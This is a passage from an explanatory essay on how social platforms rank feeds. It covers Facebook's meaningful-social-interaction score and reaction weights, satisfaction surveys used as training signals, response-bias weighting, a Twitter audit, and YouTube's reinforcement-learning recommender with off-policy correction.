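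American evidence has similar limits. Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) presents a study by Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah. In the first half of 2019, users shared posts by local Republican parties 1,684,586 times, twice as often as posts by local Democratic parties. The gap opened in the fall of 2018. Reuning and colleagues connect it to what is known about Facebook's ranking changes that year, but MSI had launched in January, and the midterm elections were also that fall.

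### What outside research adds

Independent researchers have tried to measure the political effects without access to people's feeds. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, then sampled what those pages and groups posted between 2012 and 2023. They compared the posts after January 2018 with a forecast from earlier trends. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed.

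Zaman and colleagues conclude that MSI filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. Their data cannot show this directly, because they cover what pages published, not what Facebook put in people's feeds. If the number of political posts was steady and their share rose, pages must have published fewer non-political posts than forecast. Perhaps the ranking led pages to cut back because those posts no longer reached enough people to be worth the effort. Zaman and colleagues also caution that elections and other changes at Facebook may have affected the estimates.

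Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), offer a mathematical account of how a score like MSI could favor extreme content. In their model a post's popularity determines its position, and each click adds to its popularity:

**a click alone adds 1; a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η**

The parameter η (eta) is the extra weight on social interactions. The model assumes that people with extreme views are more likely than moderates to like or share what they agree with. A higher η therefore ranks extreme posts higher, so more people click on them, which raises them further. This increases total engagement, misinformation and polarization. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that comments on news are concentrated at the ideological extremes, which gives some support to the model's assumption.

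Germano and colleagues also use surveys from before and after the change to compare Italians who formed their opinions through the internet with those who did not, and American Facebook users with non-users. Ideological extremism and hostility toward the other side grew more in the online groups. This difference is an effect of MSI only if the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the comparison cannot distinguish MSI from anything else that affected people online from 2018 onward.

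Randomized evidence on political attitudes is less alarming. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that three experiments, each altering consenting users' feeds for three months in 2020, changed what people saw and how much they engaged but did not notably change their political attitudes. Because the experiments tested individuals over a few months, they could not show whether years of MSI had changed what parties and publishers chose to post for everyone.

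### Credit along a chain of reshares

Under part of the new ranking, which Facebook called "downstream MSI", a post ranked higher if the system predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further as it passed down a chain of reshares.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter to count reactions from people reached through reshares. Two posts each earn 0.5 points from a viewer's own reactions, so they tie on that measure. Each reshare reaches 100 people. Each viewer of the first post has a 2% chance of resharing it, so one showing leads on average to 2 more viewers, who add 1 point, and then to 4 more, who add 2 points. With these two steps counted, the post scores 3.5. The second post has a 0.5% chance of being reshared by each viewer, so the same two steps add only 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875. A third step would bring the scores to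 7.5 and about 0.94.

Downstream credit extends the optimization horizon to other people's later interactions rather than the same viewer's later visits. A post can earn these extra points even though the viewer may not benefit. Facebook's researchers had also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", so the credit went disproportionately to those kinds of posts.

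In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", those that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Staff later concentrated on the downstream term, and early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health information cut the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. The tests are stronger evidence than the parties' testimony because Facebook changed one part of the ranking and observed the result, but Hagey and Horwitz don't report the size of the effect.

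Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her notes from April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was thus using MSI both to rank posts and to judge fixes to the ranking, so a fix that worked by reducing comments and reshares would have trouble meeting the standard.

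### The declining weight of anger

From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", as much as five likes. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed a stronger response. Facebook had raised the weight of all the new reactions together, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly pointed out, though many articles about the leaked documents singled out "angry". The mistake was to weight them equally, because some reactions could express dislike. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" when they disliked something, which would have led Facebook to show them more of it.

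In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to 4 points. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Proposals to reduce the weight of anger failed that year, partly because executives were wary of treating one emotion differently from another. In 2020 research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points, then around October 1 cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up.

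Politics and public relations also seem to have influenced the final number. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, according to company data scientists, and their level of activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That is true of this change but may not be true of others. Users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions contributed about 0.64 billion points, or 1% of what likes contributed, so Facebook could remove them with little effect on engagement. Comments had far higher weights, and cutting those might have reduced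 engagement much more.

### Facebook's defense

When the documents became public, Facebook responded that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions". It told Fox Business that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media, and repeated that engaging with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Zuckerberg added that polarization had stayed flat or fallen in many countries where people used social media just as heavily (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*).

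These points count against the idea that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. The company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded negative posts and that publishers and political parties were responding. National polarization trends are little help in judging that claim.

Zuckerberg also argued that a company focused on profit would not have made a change it expected to reduce time on its platform. That expectation suggests that well-being played some part. But the 2019 note recorded gains in daily users and revenue, so any sacrifice was smaller than the fall in time suggests. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, offered a more modest defense. He said that people find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to limit the damage.

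### Feed ranking after MSI

In February 2021 Facebook began reducing political content in the feed. In August it expanded tests that put less weight on whether people would comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said this was because the downsides of engagement signals outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects. Zaman and colleagues found that after the February change, the number of political posts from followed pages fell by about half a percent, with no detectable change in their share. News became less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

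Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, then moved away from the friends-first feed. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022) describes the company's plan to compete with TikTok by using AI to recommend more posts from accounts that people do not follow. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts recommendations in units such as "Suggested For You" and Reels (short videos) as part of the feed. Zuckerberg told Fortune that most new interactions between friends now happened when they sent each other content in messages. By then, people spent more than half their time in the Facebook app watching video.

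## Satisfaction surveys turned into training signals

Watch time and Facebook's interaction score are both based on behavior, from which platforms infer what people value, but platforms can also ask people directly. Facebook had used a survey to help set the weights in its score, but it didn't rank particular posts by anyone's answers. To do that, a platform would need an answer for every user and every candidate item, and it can ask about only a tiny fraction of these pairs. It therefore trains a satisfaction model on the answers it has and uses the model to predict the rest.

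Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items. Platforms send these surveys to a random sample, so the answers can be more representative than likes and comments, which often come mostly from a small fraction of users.

### Valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched on a scale of one to five stars. It then asks people who gave a low or high rating for their reasons, such as whether they found the video inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time." If someone watches a three-star video for 20 minutes and a five-star video for 8, the watch time is 28 minutes but the valued watch time is 8.

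YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict what every viewer would have given. It keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the predictions against real answers, but does not say in its account how well they match. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still improve feeds on average when a platform applies them billions of times, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person liked a particular video.

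YouTube also uses ratings to interpret other behavior. If a viewer shares nearly everything, including videos they rate one or two stars, the system gives those shares little weight.

### Rewarding only satisfying engagement

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google, gives a more detailed account of how predicted answers can train a recommender. They first presented the method at a workshop in 2021. They do not name the platform, but the system extends the YouTube recommender that Chen and colleagues had trained on rewards collected over several hours.

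The researchers first compared over two million survey answers with the same people's behavior. Those who gave higher ratings had typically watched or read a larger share of the item. But ratings varied widely among people who had watched or read the same share, so the researchers could not tell from behavior alone who was satisfied.

The platform surveys all users at the same rate, each time about an item from their recent history. People answer about 2% of the surveys, which leaves roughly one answer for every several thousand engagement signals, too few to train a large model from scratch. But the recommender has already learned from engagement data to represent each user's interests and each item as a list of numbers, and the satisfaction model takes these representations as input. Training on survey answers changes the satisfaction model's own layers but not the shared representations.

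The model counts four and five stars as satisfied and anything lower as dissatisfied, then estimates the probability *p* of a satisfied answer. Because most answers are high, a poorly trained model could predict that every item is satisfying. The researchers got the best results when they gave each dissatisfied answer three or five times the normal weight in training. They then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportions of satisfied and dissatisfied answers.

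At first the recommender trains on engagement alone, so that a poor satisfaction model cannot mislead it. Once the satisfaction model is good enough, the reward for a recommendation becomes

**reward = engagement × p, if p is above 0.75; otherwise 0**

Suppose engagement is measured in minutes. A 20-minute viewing with *p* = 0.6 falls below the threshold and scores 0, while an 8-minute viewing with *p* = 0.9 scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. Without the threshold, the longer viewing would score higher, at 20 × 0.6 = 12. In live tests, the version without the threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

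Long viewings still have an advantage above the threshold. A 20-minute viewing at *p* = 0.8 gets a reward of 16, more than twice that of the 8-minute viewing. The threshold also makes the reward sensitive to small errors in *p*. A 20-minute viewing gets 15.2 at *p* = 0.76 but nothing at *p* = 0.74, and the model is unlikely to distinguish those probabilities reliably.

A satisfaction model that had only the user's history and context predicted survey answers as well as one that had only information about the item, including how long the user spent on it, and a model with both did best. The model may therefore have learned, in large part, which users tend to give high ratings. If so, viewing by users who rate harshly could usually fall below the threshold and have little influence on what the recommender learns.

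### A month-long test

Christakopoulou and colleagues tried the new reward in one of the platform's candidate generators. For over a month, they compared users who got this version with a control group whose version learned from engagement alone. Satisfied engagement rose 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell 0.93%, both statistically significant changes.

Both figures depend on a model's predictions. Too few people answered surveys for the researchers to rely on real answers, so they used a second satisfaction model to predict an answer for every item and combined the result with measured engagement. This model differed in design and inputs from the one in the reward, but if both learned from the same kind of survey, they could share errors, for example about people who never respond. The reward also worked better when its model predicted whether a user was satisfied instead of the number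 of stars. The researchers suspect this is because the measuring model was trained that way too. Some of the measured gain could therefore reflect agreement between the two models rather than greater satisfaction.

The real survey answers moved in the same direction. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, though the paper gives no margin of error for either. Likes, dislikes and dismissals provide a better check, because the satisfaction model was not trained on them. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals fell by 3.03%.

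### One answer in 10,000 views

The short-video app Kuaishou has even fewer answers to learn from. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the possible answers are "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". Users click on fewer than 2% of these surveys, so the app collects fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

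If one model were trained on all the data together, clicks and viewing times would outweigh the survey answers. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate set of parameters on the survey answers. The main ranking model can use what these parameters have learned, but engagement data cannot overwrite it.

The system then carries the survey preferences into the main model by pairing a video that got a satisfied answer with one that got a dissatisfied answer, and training the model to score the first higher. Li and colleagues adapted this from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. The original method uses a frozen reference model to keep the model being trained from drifting too far from it. Kuaishou instead uses the survey part as the reference, which keeps learning as answers arrive.

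On logged data, the system ranked satisfying videos higher than Kuaishou's reimplementation of Google's method did. Li and colleagues then ran a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both, so better survey answers did not come with less viewing, at least during that week. The app's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

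### Asking people whether they will come back

Companies care about satisfaction partly because they expect satisfied users to return. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes a survey that asked people directly how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. Separate groups answered two older questions, about whether a video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests. Each question drew about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries, which the researchers weighted to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

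They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would watch more than a minimal number of videos the next day. The baseline model already included 28 days of past engagement, the same day's activity, and information about the video and the user.

| Survey answer added to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
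| Worth the user's time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches the user's interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a statistically significant difference. Five percentage points is a large difference for one answer about one video, and it may arise partly because the question invites people to predict their own habits. Someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully answer "very likely" whatever the video was. The 28 days of past use should account for much of this effect, but an answer can also reflect plans or moods that don't appear in the logs. That information helps predict who will return, but it doesn't help decide which video to show them.

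Bakhshi and colleagues next trained a simple model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the final ranking:

- If the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall.
- Anything in between keeps its existing score.

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Reported content fell by 1.36% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. The gain in sessions is far smaller than the gain in prediction might suggest, because it measures only the effect of reordering the videos. The control group had no added survey signal, so the test cannot show whether the new question ranks videos better than the older ones. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results cover only short-term return, not long-term value to users.

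One of the older questions has worked well in ranking, although it barely improved the forecasts in the table. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The model is a small layer that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests were correct for 48.3% of the videos they identified as matches, and the new model is correct for 63.2%. Meta uses the new model's predictions in the final ranking formula and to help select candidate videos.

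In Meta's A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, and total engagement rose 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. The rise in engagement is about ten times the rise in watch time at Kuaishou, but the two are hard to compare because Meta doesn't define total engagement or say how long the tests ran.

This question could fail in the table and still succeed in ranking because the two tasks differ. Forecasting retention means distinguishing people who will return from people who won't, whereas ranking means choosing among videos for the same person. A question that does little to predict who will return can still identify videos that make a visit better.

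In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. The tests at Meta and Kuaishou now provide some, but the published gains are only a few hundredths of a percent.

### Who answers

People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them, so a model trained on survey answers may predict everyone else's satisfaction poorly. The usual correction is to estimate each person's chance of answering and weight each answer by one divided by that chance.

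In an invented example, a platform surveys 500 keen users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% answer, and 500 reluctant users, of whom 50% are satisfied and 2% answer. It receives 50 answers from the keen group, 40 of them satisfied, and 10 from the reluctant group, 5 of them satisfied. The raw result is 45 / 60 = 75% satisfied, although the true share is 65%. With weights of 10 for each keen user and 50 for each reluctant one, the estimate becomes

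**(40 × 10 + 5 × 50) / (50 × 10 + 10 × 50) = 650 / 1,000 = 65%**

Google researchers tried this kind of weighting before they built the reward. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that ranking by the corrected predictions increased user satisfaction in live tests.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same correction at TikTok, which asks some users whether they liked a video and others whether it was suitable for the platform. In the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, the correction raised how often the model correctly ranked a video that a user disliked against one that a user did not, from 71% to 85.5%. This test could include only people who answered, and the reluctant users among them may differ from those who never did.

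In a live test, the share of survey answers that called a video sexually suggestive fell by 1.44% without the weighting correction and by 3.9% with it. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

Weighting works only if the platform has data on whatever determines who answers. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues suspect that people respond more often about items they found highly satisfying. If this is true of reluctant users, the few who answer are more satisfied than those who don't, and weighting amplifies their unrepresentative opinions. Large weights also magnify careless answers. In the example, one reluctant user who taps the wrong button shifts the estimate by five percentage points. Yu and colleagues leave the problem of random answers to future work.

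Random assignment doesn't remove response bias from an A/B test, because the change being tested can affect who answers the survey. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) tries to correct for this. Kuaishou's test may have had this problem. One of its measures, which seems to be the share of surveys that drew a positive or negative answer, rose by 1.6% to 1.7%. If more people in the treatment group answered, some of the change in satisfaction could have come from a different mix of respondents.

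### When and how to ask

Platforms usually survey people right after a video, while they still remember it. The details of the survey affect whose opinions they get. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing. This leaves out most people who rejected the video at once. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about randomly chosen recommendations, including ones users had skipped.

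Surveys shown immediately after viewing also miss regret that develops later. A survey shown during the credits would have missed Goodrow's second thoughts about the late-night film. Some platforms therefore ask about the previous session when the user next opens the app. This gives people time to reflect, but it misses users who never return, and an answer about a whole session doesn't show which video made the user satisfied or dissatisfied.

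Broader questions about satisfaction with the platform or with life are even harder to use, because most ranking changes affect the answers too little for an experiment to detect. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal results showing that Facebook's switch to ranking by meaningful social interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, compared with users who kept the old ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, which Facebook had said the switch was meant to improve.

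A survey's wording also affects its results. Several workshop participants had trouble getting answers other than four or five on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers do little to separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube once tried a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", which gave viewers more ways to rate a video above "good". People also give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world.

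### When false content satisfies people

People can be satisfied with a video that misleads them. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal fans typically give glowing survey responses to videos by their favorite stars. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, said that at a certain point "people are preaching to the choir". A personalized satisfaction model could make the problem worse, because it would learn to predict high ratings from the people most inclined to believe a false claim.

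YouTube responds by overruling the survey with the judgments of human evaluators, who assess whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful. A model extends their judgments to the rest of the site. In 2019 YouTube began demoting videos that this process classifies as borderline. It reports that watch time on such videos fell by 70% in the United States, counting only recommended videos from channels that viewers did not subscribe to.

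Surveys can still reduce the spread of false content when most people dislike it. YouTube found that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of its viewers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A false video is harder to handle when its audience likes it, because the platform has to decide whether to put accuracy above its users' ratings.

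Platforms can also choose a question because its answers support a decision they already favor. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Facebook could then use an innocuous survey question to justify demotions that would have been more controversial if it had made them on its own authority.

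### What Twitter users said they wanted

The company tests added survey predictions to rankings that still relied heavily on engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an academic audit of Twitter, compared engagement with survey answers more directly. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then described how each tweet made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

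Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Users felt worse about the other side after reading the engagement-ranked tweets.

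More recent evidence also suggests that engagement and stated preferences can diverge. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 Americans with the values they reported, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fit their values fairly well but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. This explanation is tentative because the data on individual engagement came from only 149 participants.

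Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility toward the other side than the engagement-ranked one.

Ranking by stated preferences made the feed calmer mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents, which also made it more one-sided. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favor their political side deliberately as well as by reflex.

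The effect could differ on a real platform. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the 20 tweets, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce among them, and Twitter could have drawn on a much larger pool. Nobody used the third timeline, so the study could not test whether people would keep returning to it. The study also relied on people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them.

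A small change to the scoring avoided much of the problem. There were only three possible scores, so many tweets tied, and Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to the other side, the timeline contained much less hostile content and did not increase people's exposure to their own side.

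## Reinforcement learning over viewing sessions

A satisfaction model scores one video at a time, but a recommendation can also affect what the user watches later, for example by introducing a channel that they explore for the rest of the evening. In 2012, YouTube told creators that it favored videos that led to more viewing afterward, but it didn't explain how it measured this. In 2019, Chen and colleagues published a method for training one of YouTube's candidate generators with reinforcement learning, using rewards collected over several hours.

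### From watch history to recommendation

The system first summarizes the user's history as a list of numbers called the user state. A recurrent neural network, which processes the history one event at a time, updates this state after each video by combining it with a numerical description of the video and its context, such as the page, device and time.

The policy then assigns a probability to every video in the catalog. Each video has its own list of numbers, v. The system multiplies these by the corresponding numbers in the user state, s, and adds up the products, which gives a high score to videos that suit the state. It converts the scores to probabilities:

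**π(a | s) = exp(s · vₐ) / sum of exp(s · v) over all videos**

Here π(a | s) is the probability of recommending video a to a user in state s. The sum has millions of terms, so training uses a sample of them, and the live system uses a fast search to find the videos with the highest scores.

Each logged recommendation has an immediate reward that depends on what the user did, and the reward is zero if the user did not click. The cumulative reward, R, adds the discounted rewards that followed, over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Training adjusts the policy by a rule known as REINFORCE:

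**update = R × ∇ log π(a | s)**

The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the recommended video more likely. Suppose the system recommended two videos equally often to users in the same state, and users watched for an average of 60 minutes after the first and 20 minutes after the second. Training pushes both probabilities up, but it pushes the first three times as hard. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the first video becomes more likely and the second less likely.

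### Learning from another system's choices

This rule assumes that the policy being trained also chose the videos in the data. At YouTube, other recommenders chose many of the logged videos, and the policy changes many times before its new version goes live.

Chen and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. An older system chooses worse items more often, picking the 1-point item ten times as often as the 10-point item. Without a correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the older system chose it. The best item (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10) therefore each have a 4.5% chance of being chosen, while the two middle items have the highest chance, at 13.6% each.

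Off-policy correction multiplies each update by the ratio of two probabilities:

**corrected update = π(a | s) / β(a | s) × R × ∇ log π(a | s)**

Here β is the probability that the older systems chose the video. If the new policy would choose it 4% of the time and the older systems chose it 1% of the time, each logged example counts four times. In the simulation, the corrected policy learns to choose the best item every time, even though the older system rarely chose it.

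YouTube had no record of β, because many systems contributed to the logs and some of them did not choose at random. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second model to estimate it. A very small estimate can make the ratio huge, so they capped the ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, probably because the policy learned too much from a few choices that happened to be followed by high rewards.

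Reweighting also can't reveal how users would have reacted to a video the older systems never showed, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. YouTube therefore draws some recommendations at random from the more probable videos. In one test, 5% of users got such recommendations from a model that also learned from the results. Their watch time rose 0.07%.

### The extra factor for a page of videos

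The correction above suits a system that recommends one video. Such a system does best by putting all its probability on the best video, which gives it little basis for filling the rest of a page. Chen and colleagues instead treat the page as K independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. A video misses all K draws with probability (1 − π)^K, so the chance that it appears at least once is

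**α = 1 − (1 − π)^K**

Training should now raise α instead of π. A small increase in π raises α by that increase multiplied by the derivative

**dα/dπ = K(1 − π)^(K−1)**

By the chain rule, this derivative becomes an extra factor in the update:

**top-K update = π / β × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R × ∇ log π**

With K = 1 the factor is 1, which gives the plain correction. YouTube used K = 16:

| Probability of the video in one draw (π) | Chance that it appears in 16 draws | Extra factor |
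|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

When a good video has a probability of 0.01, training raises that probability 13.8 times as strongly as under the plain correction. At 0.5, the video is almost certain to appear, so training stops raising its probability and other videos can gain some. In a second simulation, one item was worth 10 points, another 9, and the remaining eight 1 point each. The plain correction put nearly all the probability on the first item, while the top-K version with K = 2 also gave a substantial share to the second.

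The derivation assumes that users interact with at most one video on the page and that a video's reward does not depend on the others. Two videos about the same news event can therefore both get high scores, though few people would want to watch both.

### Results on YouTube

The plain correction nearly tripled the share of the candidate generator's nominations that came from outside the previously most nominated videos. Watch time did not change significantly, but users viewed 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they were enjoying themselves more. There is reason to doubt this, because before 2012 YouTube users also viewed more videos when they kept failing to find the one they wanted.

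The top-K correction then raised watch time by 0.85% compared with the plain correction, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. In later tests, going back from K = 16 to K = 1 reduced watch time by 0.66%, and using K = 2 reduced it by 0.35%. K = 32 did about as well as K = 16.

These gains don't show that a longer horizon helped, because in every experiment both groups' systems used the same reward, with the same horizon of 4 to 10 hours. The tests compared ways of learning from that reward and never compared it with an immediate one. Rawat makes a similar point and adds that the simulations leave out any effect of one day's recommendations on the user the next day.

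### What the training leaves out

Chen and colleagues describe their goal as long-term satisfaction, but their reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours covers roughly an evening. If a video keeps someone up too late and the person then avoids YouTube for a week, the cumulative reward includes the late viewing but not the week away. Some later systems reward return visits over days or weeks.

The correction is also incomplete because it uses only the ratio for the current choice. A complete version would need two more terms. One corrects for how often each policy brings users into a given state, and the other multiplies together the ratios for all later choices. These products vary enormously. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten later choices, the product is 1,024, and if it is half as likely, the product is about 0.001. A few logged sessions could then dominate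 training, so Chen and colleagues dropped both terms.

As a result, the policy learns what tends to follow a recommendation when the older systems choose the later videos. Suppose the first lesson of a piano course is worth recommending only if the second comes up later. If the older systems rarely recommended the second lesson, the logs contain little reward after the first, and training undervalues it even if the new policy would recommend both. The error is limited when the new policy is similar to the older systems, so the method is better suited to improving the existing system in small steps than to finding a very different sequence.

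The user state also leaves out recommendations that earned no reward, because Chen and colleagues assume that people rarely notice them. If people do notice them, a user who has grown tired of unappealing suggestions can have the same state as one who saw none.

### Chocolate, kale and slow changes in satisfaction

Extending the horizon to months would bring those effects into the reward but would not make them easy to learn. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, explain why with a deliberately simple model. A recommender chooses between two kinds of items. "Choc" is tempting but lowers satisfaction with the service over time, while "Kale" is less tempting and raises it. A running total, p, records what the user has seen:

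**after Kale, p becomes 0.9p + 1; after Choc, p becomes 0.9p − 1**

**satisfaction = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))**

**expected engagement = 8 × satisfaction for Choc, 2 × satisfaction for Kale**

In one of their simulations, a new user with p = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so Choc produces 4 units of engagement and Kale produces 1. Because Choc produces more at every level of satisfaction, a system that maximizes immediate engagement always shows it. Satisfaction then falls to about 0.08 and engagement to 0.6 per item. Showing only Kale raises satisfaction to 0.92 and produces 1.8 per item. A mixture does better than either alone, producing about 2.9 per item when Choc is shown every third time. The best policy shows Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc when it is high.

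A real recommender cannot observe satisfaction and has to infer it from noisy behavior. One item also changes satisfaction only slightly, so showing Choc now has nearly the same long-run value as showing Kale now, provided the system chooses well afterward. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction level, the learned values of the two actions became almost indistinguishable except where satisfaction was highest, and the resulting policies were very poor. More data of the same kind would not solve this, because it would not make the system's information about each user more precise.

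On a real platform, the effects can be spread over even longer periods. Mladenov and colleagues say that recommendations can influence users over as many as 10,000 to 100,000 events. They cite experiments in which, over months, the number and quality of ads changed how readily people clicked, and others in which more varied YouTube recommendations changed engagement similarly slowly.

Their remedy is to make the system commit to an action for several steps. The difference between five Kales and five Chocs is larger than the difference between one of each, but the uncertainty about the user at the moment of choice is the same. The larger difference is therefore easier to detect. The cost is that the system cannot switch as soon as the user's state changes. If an action's long-run value can change by at most L in one step, holding each action for k steps loses at most

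**2kL / (1 − γ)**

With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,000 × L, so the guarantee is useful only if users change very slowly. A more flexible version applies an artificial penalty whenever the system switches actions, so the system can still react to a sudden change when the gain from switching exceeds the penalty.

In simulations with γ = 0.99, holding actions nearly doubled the learned policy's performance in the best case. The switching fee helped less, and setting it too high made the policy worse than having no fee. Part of the gain from holding actions may come from better training data, since the system also tried out its actions in longer runs.

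Mladenov and colleagues did not test the remedy on a live platform, where videos are not labeled Choc or Kale. Another of their simulations is closer to what a platform could do. The system set one of five target levels of "kaleness", and the user chose from seven items presented in a way that favored those near the target. The improvement was similar. A platform would still need to measure which items improve satisfaction months later. Mladenov and colleagues also see influencing users' hidden states, for example by creating new interests, as part of the promise of reinforcement learning, though others worry that such systems could steer people.

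### Valuing a page and what users would do without it

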